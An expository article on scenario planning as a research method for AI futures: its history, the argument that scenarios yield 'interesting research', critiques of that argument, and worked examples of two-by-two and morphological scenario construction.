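# Scenario planning as a research method for studying AI futures

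## What scenarios are and how they differ from forecasts

Scenario planning is a method for thinking about an uncertain future. Users write a few contrasting accounts of how the world might develop, then ask how their present plans and beliefs would fare in each. American military analysts and French civil planners began using it in the 1950s. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the early 1970s, and governments and academics also adopted it. Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of its newer subjects. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios for the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the British Government Office for Science (2026), sets out five.

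In this field, a scenario is a structured description of one plausible future, written for a stated user and purpose rather than as a prediction. A scenario set is a small group of scenarios, usually two to five, meant to be read together. The fullest academic definition is in *Scenarios as a scholarly methodology to produce "interesting research"* (Ramirez, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2015), which describes scenarios as a small, made-to-order set of "equally plausible future contexts". These contexts are what happens around the user, whatever the user decides. Scenarios for a hospital board, for example, would cover the price of AI systems, the law on medical liability and the supply of nurses, but not the board's own choices. Because a scenario describes a particular user's surroundings, it is always written for someone, unlike a forecast, which is for anyone.

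The scenario planning literature has a reputation for confusion about what "scenario" means. To check whether this reputation is deserved, Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, searched a library of scholarly texts going back to 1967 for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are". They found 405 passages, kept the 77 that amounted to definitions, and counted how often words appeared in them. Six features recurred. A scenario is about the future, concerns outside forces, is possible and coherent, takes the form of a story or description, belongs to a set, and differs meaningfully from the others in the set.

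The agreement is real, but it partly reflects the sample. Most of the texts came from the tradition that grew out of Shell's work. Spaniol and Rowland also discarded statements about what scenarios are not, so their count could not capture the contrast with forecasts. The two features concerning sets made up only about a fifth of the vocabulary. That is weak support for a feature the method relies on heavily, because readers can easily mistake a single story about the future for a prediction.

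### The same question as a forecast and as a scenario

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, that someone can later score against events. Many forecasters extrapolate from past trends, so Eionet's *Foresight Dictionary* ties forecasting to a "surprise-free" future.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that an AI system can finish by itself, defining length as the time a person would need for the same task. According to METR figures reported by the Government Office for Science, the length that leading systems could manage with about 50% success rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. To give an invented example, a forecaster might use these figures to claim that there is an 80% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system will succeed half the time on software tasks that take a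 person a working month.

A forecaster can reach such a claim by extrapolating from past doubling rates. A working month is about 167 hours, a little under four doublings from 12 hours. Hobbs and colleagues give a historical rate of one doubling every seven months, which puts the month-long task in the spring of 2028. The two British figures imply a doubling roughly every three months, which puts it in early 2027. At the end of 2028, anyone can check whether it has happened. A common scoring rule squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the thing has happened and 0.64 if it hasn't, with lower scores being better.

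In the scenario that Hobbs and colleagues call "Progress Continues", AI systems in 2030 can do many professional computer tasks that might take a human a month, but they still struggle to learn continually and to cope with messy real-world situations. People give them high-level directions and limits, within which they often work with considerable autonomy. The scenario covers almost the same subject matter as the forecast, but it has no probability attached and is used differently. A ministry that plans to recruit junior programmers can use it to "stress-test" the plan, as practitioners call it, by asking whether the plan still makes sense in that world. It then asks the same about "Progress Stalls", where AI handles tasks of some hours and needs detailed prompting and review. If the plan works in only one of the two scenarios, the ministry has learned that the plan depends on how AI progresses,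 and this holds whichever future arrives.

Scenarios and forecasts overlap. Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated trends to make their scenarios concrete, and *Scenario forecasting*, a chapter in the OTexts forecasting textbook, treats scenarios as another way to generate forecasts, though each scenario may be improbable. A sentence taken from a scenario can look exactly like a forecast. The difference lies in how the writer intends the statement to be used and whether anyone has agreed to be scored on its accuracy.

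To call a scenario plausible is to judge that it could happen and that its parts are consistent with one another, without saying how probable it is. So "equally plausible" does not mean that each of four scenarios has a 25% chance. Hobbs and colleagues claim only that the evidence is too weak to discount any of theirs. Judgements of plausibility also depend on who makes them. In *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) describe a team of planners at NASA's Johnson Space Center who wrote scenarios that gave a role to commercial spaceflight. The centre's leaders rejected the scenarios at a retreat in 2006, many believing that private companies would not realistically fly people into space. SpaceX, a private company, has carried NASA's astronauts since 2020.

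### Three questions about the future

Lena Börjeson and colleagues, in *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), defined "scenario" broadly enough to include forecasts, because many practitioners use the word that way. They sorted studies of the future by what the user wants to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how someone can reach a particular target. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, match these questions to predictive, explorative and normative modes of thinking. The summary in FoAM's *scenario methods* divides each mode into two types.

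| Question | Kind of scenario | Two types | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will happen? | Predictive | Forecast: the likely course of events. What-if: the likely course given some stated event | How many programming jobs will exist in 2030? How many if a new law restricts AI coding tools? |
| What can happen? | Explorative | External: developments outside the user's control. Strategic: what may follow from the user's own choices | What might AI be able to do by 2030? What might follow if a city put AI in its schools? |
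| How can a target be reached? | Normative | Preserving: adjust the present system. Transforming: change its structure | How could a health service halve its waiting lists with AI, inside its present structure or by replacing it? |

The British scenarios are explorative and external. They leave out any intervention by the UK government so that officials can test policies against them. Normative work often uses backcasting, which starts from a desired future and works backward to the steps that would lead to it.

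Börjeson and colleagues acknowledge that the early scenario writers would have refused to count predictions as scenarios. That narrower usage is more helpful for AI, where confusing stories with predictions does the most damage. Under it, a prediction is a forecast rather than a scenario. Ramirez and colleagues' definition is narrower still. It fits external scenarios well but normative ones rather badly, because a path to a chosen target has to include the user's own actions.

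### From war planning to public policy

The early scenario writers were mostly Herman Kahn and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research group that worked for the US Air Force. *Scenario success criteria* (Bradfield, 2012) describes their problem, which was that the Department of Defense had to choose weapons that would take years to develop, without knowing what the political world would look like by then or what other countries would have built. Kahn thought military planning rested on wishful thinking, and wrote scenarios of an accidental nuclear war to show it. In one account that Spaniol and Rowland repeat, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the name "scenario", an old Hollywood term, because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough. Kahn liked it because it emphasized making up a story over making a forecast.

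Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, notes that Kahn saw no use for probabilities in scenario work. Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, argues that scenarios force analysts to deal with details that an abstract treatment would skip, and that they can serve as artificial case histories where real cases are few. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, for example, so there was no record to study. When critics complained that scenarios might be divorced from reality, Kahn replied that scenarios were not predictions, and that nobody could be sure what was divorced from a reality that had not happened yet. That reply is fair, but it could be used to defend any scenario, and Kahn accepted that particular scenarios could be bad. He also called plausibility a great virtue but warned against considering only the most plausible cases, because real history is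 full of events that "a man who knew no history" might not believe.

Companies turned to scenario planning because their forecasts were failing. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, found that by the end of the 1960s many corporate planners thought their firms had invested millions in futures that would never come, based on models that extended recent data. Pierre Wack, who ran the business environment division of Shell's planning department from 1971 to 1981, argued in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually right. They work while the world stays much the same but fail at large shifts, when people most need them. In the summer of 1981, for instance, the median of five prominent forecasts had the American economy growing by 2.1% the following year, but it shrank by 1.8%.

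Wack's first attempt, at Shell's French company, combined the question of whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce with the question of whether France would loosen or keep its control of the oil market. This gave four scenarios, an early case of what planners now call the two-by-two method. Wack judged them close to useless because they restated uncertainties that managers already knew about. He got better scenarios by studying and sorting the driving forces, the factors in the wider world that shape how the subject of a study develops. Some are predetermined, meaning that the event has already occurred and only its consequences are still to come. Wack's example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, after which one can confidently predict that something extraordinary will happen within about a week at Benares, far downstream. Others are critical uncertainties, which matter a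 great deal but have unknown outcomes.

Separating what was already settled from what was still uncertain changed how Shell's planners saw the oil market. They went through the producing countries one at a time and saw that Iran's reserves would start to fall within the decade, which gave Iran a reason to stop expanding production and push for higher prices. Future supply, which had looked uncertain, was already partly settled. In 1972, Shell's top managers saw scenarios of a price shock, which came in 1973. This is the method's founding success story, but it comes largely from the people who ran the exercise. Four decades later, Bradfield reviewed the literature and found plenty of testimony to the benefits of scenarios but few empirical studies that tested them.

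Scenario planning began separately in France, where the philosopher Gaston Berger founded a centre in the 1950s for what he called *la prospective*, based on the view that people can make the future rather than just wait for it. Its scenarios described a desirable France and were meant to guide policy, and French planners used the approach in the national plan for 1960 to 1965. A third school, also from the United States, adjusted statistical trends for the estimated probability of unusual events. The three schools correspond quite closely to Börjeson's three questions. Planners who follow Shell's approach ask what can happen, those in the French school first asked how to reach a desirable future, and those who adjust trends ask what will happen.

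Surveys cited by Bradfield found that 46% of the thousand largest American industrial firms were using scenarios by 1981. Interest then dipped, but recovered after the terrorist attacks of 2001. Techniques also multiplied. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) counts 23 variations, and *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) quotes another scholar's verdict of "methodological chaos".

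Scenario planning has also spread further into government and company reporting. Many governments, notably in Europe, now have foresight teams (Townend, Baden and colleagues, *Anticipating futures*, 2025), and some companies must use climate scenarios in their public reports. Such requirements have not always helped. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of 24 large Australian companies in which many treated the exercise as box-ticking. Academic researchers had occasionally used scenarios as a tool, but in 2015 Ramirez and colleagues proposed them as a scholarly method in their own right, one that could produce "interesting research", meaning research that contradicts some of its readers' assumptions.

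### Who takes part, and why AI attracts the method

For most of this history, experts wrote scenarios for generals, executives or officials. Research on AI futures often also involves lay participants, who have no professional training in AI or the field under study, and community participants, who take part as members of a particular place or group whose future the study explores. A bus driver from Leeds who reads a set of national AI scenarios and says which ones seem believable is a lay participant. If the same driver joins other Leeds residents to work out what AI might do to their city, the driver is a community participant. A software engineer who lives next door and joins them is also a community participant, but not a lay one. More than 70 experts contributed to the first British set, and the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* adds findings from a public engagement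 exercise on how people saw the results. Townend and colleagues mention a larger role, in which communities help to broaden the scenarios themselves.

Scenario planning suits AI for reasons that Kahn and Wack would have recognised, including how quickly AI changes. The British office wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026. Its staff kept the critical uncertainties almost unchanged, including how fast AI improves, who controls it and whether countries cooperate, but they had to rewrite all the supporting evidence.

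Precedents are also scarce. Forecasters can extrapolate from good data on how AI systems perform in tests, but they have much less evidence about what happens to a labour market or an alliance when machines can do most cognitive work. This shortage of evidence makes Kahn's artificial case histories appealing.

The specialists whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted had little confidence that they could predict the rate of AI progress to 2030. Researchers disagree even about how current systems work. Some think the systems succeed mainly through sophisticated memorisation, in which case progress could reach a limit, but others dispute this. The OECD scenarios therefore range from a plateau near the capabilities of late 2025 to systems that broadly surpass humans. Anyone who commissions a single forecast has to decide whose view to trust, or average views based on incompatible assumptions about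 the technology. A set of scenarios can present these views separately and let a user plan for each. The drawback is that well-supported and weak views get equal space. The British report puts estimates of likelihood outside its scope, and Hobbs and colleagues also declined to give any, so readers must judge for themselves how likely each scenario is.

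## The argument that scenarios produce interesting research

Scenarios can lead readers to question their assumptions, even without the probabilities needed to say what to expect. Ramirez and colleagues based their 2015 case for scenarios as a scholarly method on this idea. They took their standard of success, "interesting research", from an essay on why some social theories become famous while others, developed just as carefully, are forgotten.

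### What makes a claim interesting

Davis (1971), in *That's Interesting!*, examined many well-known social theories, most of them sociological, and found that they share a form: what seems to be X is really not X. Readers find a claim obvious if it confirms what they believe, irrelevant if it has nothing to do with their beliefs, and absurd if it denies everything they believe about a subject. Interesting claims deny only part of what readers assume, which is why the definition of interesting research includes the words "some, but not all".

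Davis sorted these denials into twelve forms, each of which can run in either direction. For instance, a theorist can argue that something that seems stable is changing, or that something that seems to be changing is stable. The table shows six of the forms, each in one direction. Its claims about AI are invented examples and may well be false.

| Form | What readers assume | Davis's example of a denial | An invented claim about AI |
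|---|---|---|---|
| Co-existence | Two things cannot exist together | Freud: a person can love and hate at once | A company can automate most of its programming and still hire more programmers |
| Stabilization | Something is permanent | Marx: capitalist society is about to change suddenly | The leading AI companies will soon lose a lead that looks secure |
| Evaluation | Something is good | Nietzsche: Christian morality is bad | AI tutors that pupils like leave them knowing less |
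| Generalization | Something is universal | Malinowski: some societies have no Oedipus complex | Fear of losing work to AI is common only in rich countries |
| Function | Something works badly | Merton: political machines serve their communities efficiently | Slow approval gets AI into hospitals sooner, because doctors trust what passes |
| Causation | One thing causes another | Becker: labelling people as deviants causes their odd behaviour, which others had taken for the cause of the label | Companies buy AI because they have already decided to cut staff |

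Whether a claim is interesting depends on who hears it. Davis argues that experts form a field by rejecting something the public believes, and that this rejection then becomes the field's own assumption. A researcher who overturns that assumption excites colleagues but often tells everyone else what they already believed. For example, if a team showed that the reasoning a chatbot writes out determines its answer, researchers who had come to doubt this would be interested, but many users would find it obvious. Anyone who runs a study with both AI researchers and lay participants therefore has to say whose assumptions the result contradicts.

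Davis was describing how theories attract attention, and wrote that the truth of a theory has "very little to do with its impact". People can go on finding a theory interesting after others have refuted it. Davis identified interesting theories by looking for those in wide circulation. The essay also includes a warning for anyone who uses it as a recipe. An author who wants to overturn an assumption must first persuade readers that they hold it. Readers who don't hold it will accuse the author of attacking a straw man.

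### Why management scholars wanted more of it

Management scholars turned this description into a goal. In 2006 Bartunek, Rynes and Ireland reported a survey in which 67 board members of the *Academy of Management Journal* explained what makes an article "most interesting". According to Ramirez and colleagues, 57% named a challenge to established theory or an "aha" moment, 46% named new theory, 31% usable knowledge and 28% the power to stimulate further work. Members could give more than one answer. The top two answers differ by only about seven people, and the survey covers only one journal's board. The members' preferences still matter because they help decide what gets published.

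Alvesson and Sandberg (2012), in *Has Management Studies Lost Its Way?*, blamed the shortage of such articles on what they call gap-spotting, in which a researcher reads earlier studies with approval or mild criticism, finds something those studies haven't covered, and covers it. For example, if someone had shown that AI tools speed up new call-centre staff more than experienced ones, a gap-spotter might check whether the same holds for paralegals. The answer may be sound, but the gap-spotter has not asked whether the first study measured the right thing, or whether speed was a sensible way to think about the work.

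Much of their explanation concerns incentives. Governments rate universities by the articles they publish in listed journals, top journals accept as few as 5% of submissions, and editors want to know what each article adds to the literature. One managing editor, who had read more than 19,000 reviews in 26 years at another leading journal, advised authors they would struggle to show a contribution unless they could argue that they filled an important gap. Researchers respond by settling into narrow areas where they know the literature, the people and the rules.

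Alvesson and Sandberg concede that gap-spotting can lead to important work, and that a challenge to an assumption makes sense only in relation to what scholars already know. Their evidence for the shortage is mostly testimony from editors and senior academics, and they tend to treat "interesting" and "influential" as the same thing, much as Davis did. They asked for methods that would stimulate challenging ideas more directly, and Ramirez and colleagues offered scenarios as one.

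### How scenarios could produce surprises

According to this argument, scenarios lead researchers to study the surroundings of their subject, which they often leave in the background. In a hypothetical study of whether nurses will accept an AI system that ranks patients by urgency, a researcher would probably ask nurses about the system and leave out hospital finances and staffing. A scenario study would make these part of the subject. Ramirez and colleagues think this helps most where the surroundings are too uncertain to document well.

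Considering the same question in contrasting futures then reveals its assumptions. The nurses might welcome the system in a future with severe staff shortages but resist it in one where hospitals are cutting jobs. If so, the original question relied on an unstated assumption about staffing, which participants can now debate. Ramirez and colleagues describe this as adding "what if" questions to the more usual ones about what drives a trend and how.

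Next, the researchers revise the scenarios in rounds. They draft them from interviews, show them to people who did not help write them, and rework them in response to criticism before showing them to the next group. According to Ramirez and colleagues, this makes the inquiry "accessible, transparent, testable and contestable", and works as a kind of peer review. Because officials and managers criticise the drafts alongside academics, the results should also be usable outside universities. Ramirez and colleagues present the method as a complement to surveys and statistical models, which in the three fields they examined mostly project past trends forward.

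Similar ideas had appeared before. A 2013 project on the future of agriculture used scenarios to draw up 37 research questions under five headings, and the project team thought the exercise had reduced the influence of each researcher's own discipline. A post on Oxford University Press's OUPblog recommends scenarios for generating policy-relevant research in political science. However, the agricultural project produced only questions, while Ramirez and colleagues claimed findings.

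### Shops in India, migrants to Europe and tourists in Tulum

Those findings come from three studies at the University of Oxford. Three of the article's four authors each worked on one of them, and the fourth, Rafael Ramirez, discussed method with each of the three early on.

The Indian study began in 2009, during a political fight over whether to open the country's shop trade to large modern retailers. Some politicians argued that modernisation would inevitably kill off traditional shops and put many people out of work. Academic theory supported this prediction, because Western research treated ever larger, more efficient shops as the main path of development. Over 26 months, two researchers interviewed nine people, drafted four scenarios by the two-by-two method, and revised them in workshops, one with 20 retail practitioners and academics from various countries and others with 60 people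 from Indian retail and policy.

Participants repeatedly raised two driving forces, regulation and consumer behaviour. Indian shoppers were torn between tradition and modernity, and different social groups might resolve this tension differently. Politicians wanted credit for liberalising the trade but no blame for ruining small shopkeepers, who are a large group of voters. The researchers concluded that traditional and modern shops would exist side by side, which is a claim about co-existence in Davis's scheme, and that the politics of retailing can matter far more than the economics.

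Three researchers ran the migration study over 24 months, also starting in 2009. In public debate, people assumed that Europe would keep attracting migrants and had to control their numbers, and that poorer countries had an endless supply of low-skilled workers. Twenty-five experts and other interested people attended the first workshop. Besides migration scholars, the project included business leaders, trade unionists and officials of international organisations. The team then surveyed a wider network online about its first scenarios and used respondents' questions to refine them. Participants in a second workshop criticised the refined scenarios. For a third workshop, the team invited a few specialists in demography, technology, social and cultural change, and the environment.

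The new claims were that Europe's appeal to migrants would depend on how its opportunities compared with those elsewhere, and that the supply of low-skilled workers might shrink. Family sizes were changing in North Africa, and people across the world wanted more education, which might make them less willing to do low-skilled jobs. European governments might therefore have to compete for migrants. Davis would call this a denial of stability. The demographic part rested on population trends that Pierre Wack at Shell would have called predetermined, and demographers could have supplied them without any scenarios. The workshops seem to have added a reason to connect those trends with immigration policy. The study also raised new research questions, including whether robots would reduce the need for service workers in healthcare.

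The third study was a doctoral project on how the tourist region of Tulum, on Mexico's Caribbean coast, could adapt to climate change by 2030. The researcher worked on it for 15 months, ten of them in the field, and wrote two draft scenarios from 19 interviews. After two focus group sessions, 28 people met for a one-day workshop in March 2010. Project participants included government officials, tourism businesses, environmental groups and leaders of the local Mayan community. They identified 23 measures for adapting to climate change, set priorities for three periods between 2010 and 2030, and listed 33 barriers.

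In this case the assumption was that mass tourism, with its large hotels, was the only real way to make the region rich. The new claim was that more environmentally friendly tourism, together with long-term planning of coastal land, could help the region better withstand storms and rising seas. This is a denial of evaluation, because something that had looked good now looked dangerous. The scenarios did less to help participants think further ahead, and participants still found it easier to name urgent measures for the next few years than for later periods. Ramirez and colleagues call the Tulum results exploratory, since a single day left little time to compare measures.

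### How much the scenarios contributed

All three studies contradicted a common assumption, but it is hard to tell how much the scenarios contributed. None of the teams compared scenarios with another method on the same question. The nine Indian interviews alone, or an ordinary seminar with the same guests, might have produced the idea that small shops would survive. A better test would record what participants assume at the start, then randomly assign some to build scenarios and others to discuss the same background material. Outsiders who did not know which group wrote each result could then judge how far it departed from the recorded assumptions.

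Ramirez and colleagues also mention a scenario project with unsurprising results. In 2009 the OECD published scenarios of migration to its member countries, made with the same two-by-two method, and these largely showed current trends continuing. They thought the OECD had left the method's potential untapped. They may be right, but if so, much of the credit for a surprising result belongs to the researchers' skill, the choice of participants or the number of rounds. Also, the three successes that Ramirez and colleagues chose from their own work cannot show how often scenario studies turn out like the OECD's.

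Ramirez and colleagues were also judging their own work, which is a common problem in the field. *The Scenario Planning Paradox* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) repeats the psychologist Philip Tetlock's complaint that scenario consultants, when pressed for proof, have offered only anecdotes, "invariably self-promoting ones". Ramirez and colleagues point to follow-on work as a sign of success. Three Indian retail companies and two British associations commissioned workshops from the retail team, and a non-profit organisation asked the migration team to study the Horn of Africa. This is decent evidence that people found the workshops useful. The Indian companies said they wanted "non-obvious" insights, but clients can value such insights even when they are wrong. In Mexico, the national climate change institute accepted the method as valid and could apply the findings to questions such as the role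 of municipalities in climate regulation. That is stronger evidence of practical use, although the institute had also supported the workshop.

The comparison with peer review is partly justified, because outsiders criticised the drafts and the teams changed them. Many scenario studies get no outside criticism because they belong to a client and nobody else sees them. But journal reviewers normally don't help write the work they judge and can recommend rejecting it, whereas workshop guests were helping to build the scenarios they were reviewing. The same factors came up in workshop after workshop, which the Indian team took as a sign of validity, but each later group started from scenarios that the team had already built around those factors. It would have been far more convincing if several groups had started from scratch and reached the same two driving forces.

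The article is also inconsistent about the order of the workshops. In the main text, the workshop at an international retail conference comes last and serves as the final peer review of the Indian scenarios. In the appendix, it comes before the workshops with Indian participants, in which case the finished scenarios had no such outside check.

Davis's straw man is also a worry. The belief that modern retail would destroy small shops was plainly part of Indian public debate. It is less clear that many people believed in the article's "infinite number" of low-skilled migrants, and few migration scholars would have claimed this. Ramirez and colleagues' definition of interesting research depends on what readers believed beforehand, but they give no measure of it.

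### Whether an interesting claim is true

Some management scholars now think the pursuit of interesting research was a mistake. Tsang (2021), in *What's Wrong with Writing and Publishing Interesting Academic Articles?*, argues that being interesting is not in itself a virtue of a scientific theory. Pillutla and Thau (2013), in *Organizational sciences' obsession with "that's interesting!"*, warn that favoring counterintuitive ideas can lead to findings that other researchers cannot replicate. They would prioritize the problem a study sets out to solve.

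Surprising claims might fail more often because fewer of them are true to begin with. Suppose a test detects 80% of true claims and wrongly supports 5% of false ones. If half the claims tested are true, about 94% of those that pass will be true. If the claims contradict well-founded beliefs, so that only one in ten is true, the figure drops to 64%. A scenario workshop is a weaker filter, because participants judge whether a claim is plausible, and many false claims are plausible.

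*Scientific apophenia in strategic management research* examines 300 papers from leading outlets in a neighbouring field. It estimates that 24% to 40% of statistically significant results would lose their significance if researchers repeated the studies, and that in about half of these cases the true effect is close to zero. The estimate covers findings of every kind, so it doesn't show that pursuing interesting claims causes the failures.

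The risk of contradicting an assumption depends on how well supported it is. According to the researchers, the Indian belief about small shops rested on Western experience and little understanding of how Indian retail worked. Denying a belief like that carries little risk, unlike contradicting a well-tested result in physics.

In reply to the charge that their claims may be false, Ramirez and colleagues place scenarios among the methods that explore rather than evaluate, and cite the view that statements about the future are neither true nor false. They also quote Thomas Chermack, a scholar of scenario planning, who wrote in 2007 that building scenarios is a way of theorising but that it would be "inappropriate to substitute scenario planning for empirical research". On this view, scenario builders propose ideas and other researchers test them.

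That is a sensible division of labour, but the article doesn't keep to it. It describes the Indian findings as "verified" by rounds of revision and concludes that traditional and modern retailing "will therefore co-exist in India", which is a vague forecast. The politicians had claimed that modern retail must destroy small shops. One possible future in which the shops survive would be enough to refute that claim. A scenario can cast serious doubt on the claim by describing such a future, though a workshop's opinion that the future is possible does not prove that it is. Showing that the shops will survive takes evidence about prices, wages, rents and the law.

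The claims also differ in how easily later events could count against them. Sales figures could test the Indian claim, but someone would first have to decide how much trade small shops must keep, since even one surviving corner shop would technically count as co-existence. The statement that Europe's future appeal is uncertain fits almost any outcome. The claim about shrinking labour surpluses is easier to test because employment and population data could contradict it, although the claim is only that there "may not be" large surpluses in some countries. Testing the Tulum claim would require a stretch of coast that had tried the alternative, and the study's horizon runs to 2030.

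Davis's own measure of interest, wide circulation, is much easier to apply. The Scopus database of academic literature records 169 citations of the article by Ramirez and colleagues. Those citations show that the proposal attracted attention, but by Davis's account it could have done so even if it was wrong.

### The scenario planning paradox

Scenario planning has been described as "methodological chaos" since 2001, and in 2002 Chermack called its theory "dismal". Spaniol and Rowland quote many articles that repeat one or both criticisms and then offer a remedy. Some import theory from elsewhere, including complexity science and Zen philosophy, while others propose a new way to classify the methods. Each contribution looks reasonable by itself, but together they add unrelated theories and competing classifications, which gives the next author better grounds for the same complaint. Reviewers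 have little motive to object, since some of them have justified their own papers in the same way. Spaniol and Rowland call this the scenario planning paradox and admit that their own article adds to the repetition.

They count Ramirez and colleagues among the repeaters. This is accurate but slightly unfair, because the 2015 article mentions the chaos only to move on to something else, and proposes no new classification. The article does fit a related pattern, because it endorses the criticism of gap-spotting and then justifies its own proposal partly by pointing to a gap: nobody had made the proposal before, as far as Ramirez and colleagues knew.

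Spaniol and Rowland offer two solutions and don't choose between them. Scholars could treat the many theories and methods as a strength and stop calling the field poor. Or they could accept the complaint, stop adding new theories and methods, and do much more empirical work to find out which ones are worth keeping. The first might suit consultants, who can pick whatever works for a client. Researchers who want to publish findings from scenarios need the second, because their readers have to know whether a surprising result came from the method, the participants or the person running the workshop. That work would be expensive. All three Oxford teams reported that the method took a great deal of time and money, and the Indian team, which let participants attend for free, thought future workshops would have to cover their own costs. A proper comparison would need a second group of participants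 and roughly twice the budget.

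## How a set of AI scenarios is built

Scenario builders start with dozens of uncertainties, which could combine into thousands of futures, and finish with about four or five stories. Most of their work is deciding what to leave out, so readers have to examine those decisions to know what the method contributed to a finding.

### The two-by-two method on an AI question

A hypothetical college that trains bookkeepers wants to know how AI might change accounts work in its region by 2035. Its staff first interview accountants, owners of small firms, software sellers and recent graduates about what they expect and what they would most like to know about 2035. *The Futures Toolkit*, the British government's handbook for this kind of exercise, includes an interview technique called Seven Questions for this stage.

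The college draws up a list of driving forces from the interviews. In the toolkit's *Driver Mapping* (2024) worksheet, groups brainstorm under set headings, usually political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental, which keeps people from the same profession from listing only forces in their own field. Participants then place each force on a grid by its importance and the certainty of its outcome. The number of school leavers is important but fairly certain, because nearly everyone who will turn 16 in the region in 2035 is already alive, so it goes into every story. The forces that are both important and uncertain are called the critical uncertainties.

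A workshop that follows the toolkit's scenarios worksheet needs at least ten of these. Groups describe each one as a line between two opposite outcomes, sort the lines into two categories, such as technological and social, and vote for the most important line in each. The college's participants might choose one line for whether AI can keep a firm's books without close checking, and another for whether the law still requires a qualified person to sign the accounts. Crossing the two lines gives four futures.

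| | The law requires a qualified signature | The law requires no signature |
|---|---|---|
| AI's bookkeeping needs close checking | Birch: firms hire juniors to check the AI's work, and accountants sign it | Hazel: small firms skip the checks to save money, and repairing bad accounts becomes a trade |
| AI keeps the books reliably | Rowan: a few accountants sign for hundreds of firms, and juniors can't get the experience to qualify | Willow: most firms employ nobody for accounts, and former bookkeepers sell business advice |

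Groups move round the room, spending 15 minutes on each future and adding to what others have written about work, education, politics and daily life. Then they name the futures. The worksheet suggests names with a common theme, such as trees or films, and warns against giving a positive name to the future they prefer. The workshop takes less than three and a half hours. Afterwards someone writes up the four stories, perhaps as newspaper headlines or as a day in one person's life.

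The college can now test its plans against the scenarios. Doubling the places on its basic bookkeeping course looks sensible only in Birch. A course on finding and explaining errors in accounts would also be useful in Hazel, and might help the advisers in Willow.

### What two axes leave out

Ten uncertainties with two outcomes each can combine in 1,024 ways. Each of the college's four scenarios fixes two of the ten and leaves eight open, so "Birch" could describe 256 different futures. The writer has to fill in the other eight or ignore them, usually without a vote. A long regional recession might matter more to the college than either axis, but the writer decides whether to include one.

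The vote also greatly affects which stories get written. If five of the uncertainties are technological and five are social, participants could have chosen any of 25 pairs of axes, and each pair would have produced four different stories.

An axis can also combine two questions without anyone noticing. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) guide to the method gives an example axis for the pace of AI adoption that runs from "Rapid, equitable adoption" to "Slow, uneven adoption". This axis merges speed with fairness, so it leaves out a future many people worry about, in which AI spreads quickly but mainly benefits the rich.

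The axes may also depend on each other. If politicians would drop the signature rule once AI proved reliable, Rowan could exist only briefly, and the college would effectively have three futures. UNDP advises users to consider how the forces influence one another, but a grid of four equal boxes doesn't show this.

FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty* notes that the technique tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present. That seems right, since participants take the issues they already argue about and push each one to its extremes. Wack made a similar complaint about his first four scenarios at Shell. FoAM sees some value in this, because an exaggerated present can make the current situation clearer. But the technique is a poor way to find something nobody in the room has thought of.

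### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

Morphological analysis lets scenario builders keep more than two uncertainties. They list every combination of outcomes, then remove those that are internally inconsistent. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), from Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), applies this method to AI. GO-Science built the scenarios quickly in 2023 for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November.

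Through research and workshops, the team identified 27 smaller uncertainties and grouped them into five: how capable AI becomes, how open access to it is, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. The team then described two extreme outcomes for each of the five in 2030. For capability, the extremes are AI that responds to requests under human oversight and AI that acts without human input, improves itself and can set its own goals.

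Five axes with two extremes each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. Judging 32 whole worlds is hard, so the team compared outcomes two at a time. Five axes make 10 pairs with four cells each, for a total of 40 cells to check. For capability and access, the cells are high and open, high and controlled, low and open, and low and controlled. If the team decides that one cell is impossible, it discards every world that contains it. Each cell fixes two axes and leaves the other three free, so this removes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 32 worlds.

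A second forbidden pairing often removes fewer than eight more, because some of its worlds have already gone. Here is an invented sequence:

| Pairing forbidden | Worlds removed | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| High capability with open access | 8 | 24 |
| Open access with high use | 4 | 20 |
| High use with weak safety | 4 | 16 |
| Weak safety with high cooperation | 3 | 13 |

GO-Science's team also reached 13, but must have done so differently, because one of its final scenarios combines high capability with open access. Its methodology chapter gives the totals but doesn't list the pairings the team ruled out, so outsiders would struggle to repeat this step. Experts then voted to find five of the 13 that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". Finally, the team restored some of the detail lost by using extremes, wrote the stories, and scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on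 every axis.

| Axis | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Open access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Only the listing of the 32 combinations was automatic, and people had to use their judgement before and after it. When the team defined the axes, for instance, it put wide use, openness with the public and positive public feeling at the same end of the "use" axis, so none of the 32 combinations included AI that everybody uses and most people resent. The writers partly brought that possibility back in "AI Disrupts the Workforce", where businesses prosper but the public turns against AI.

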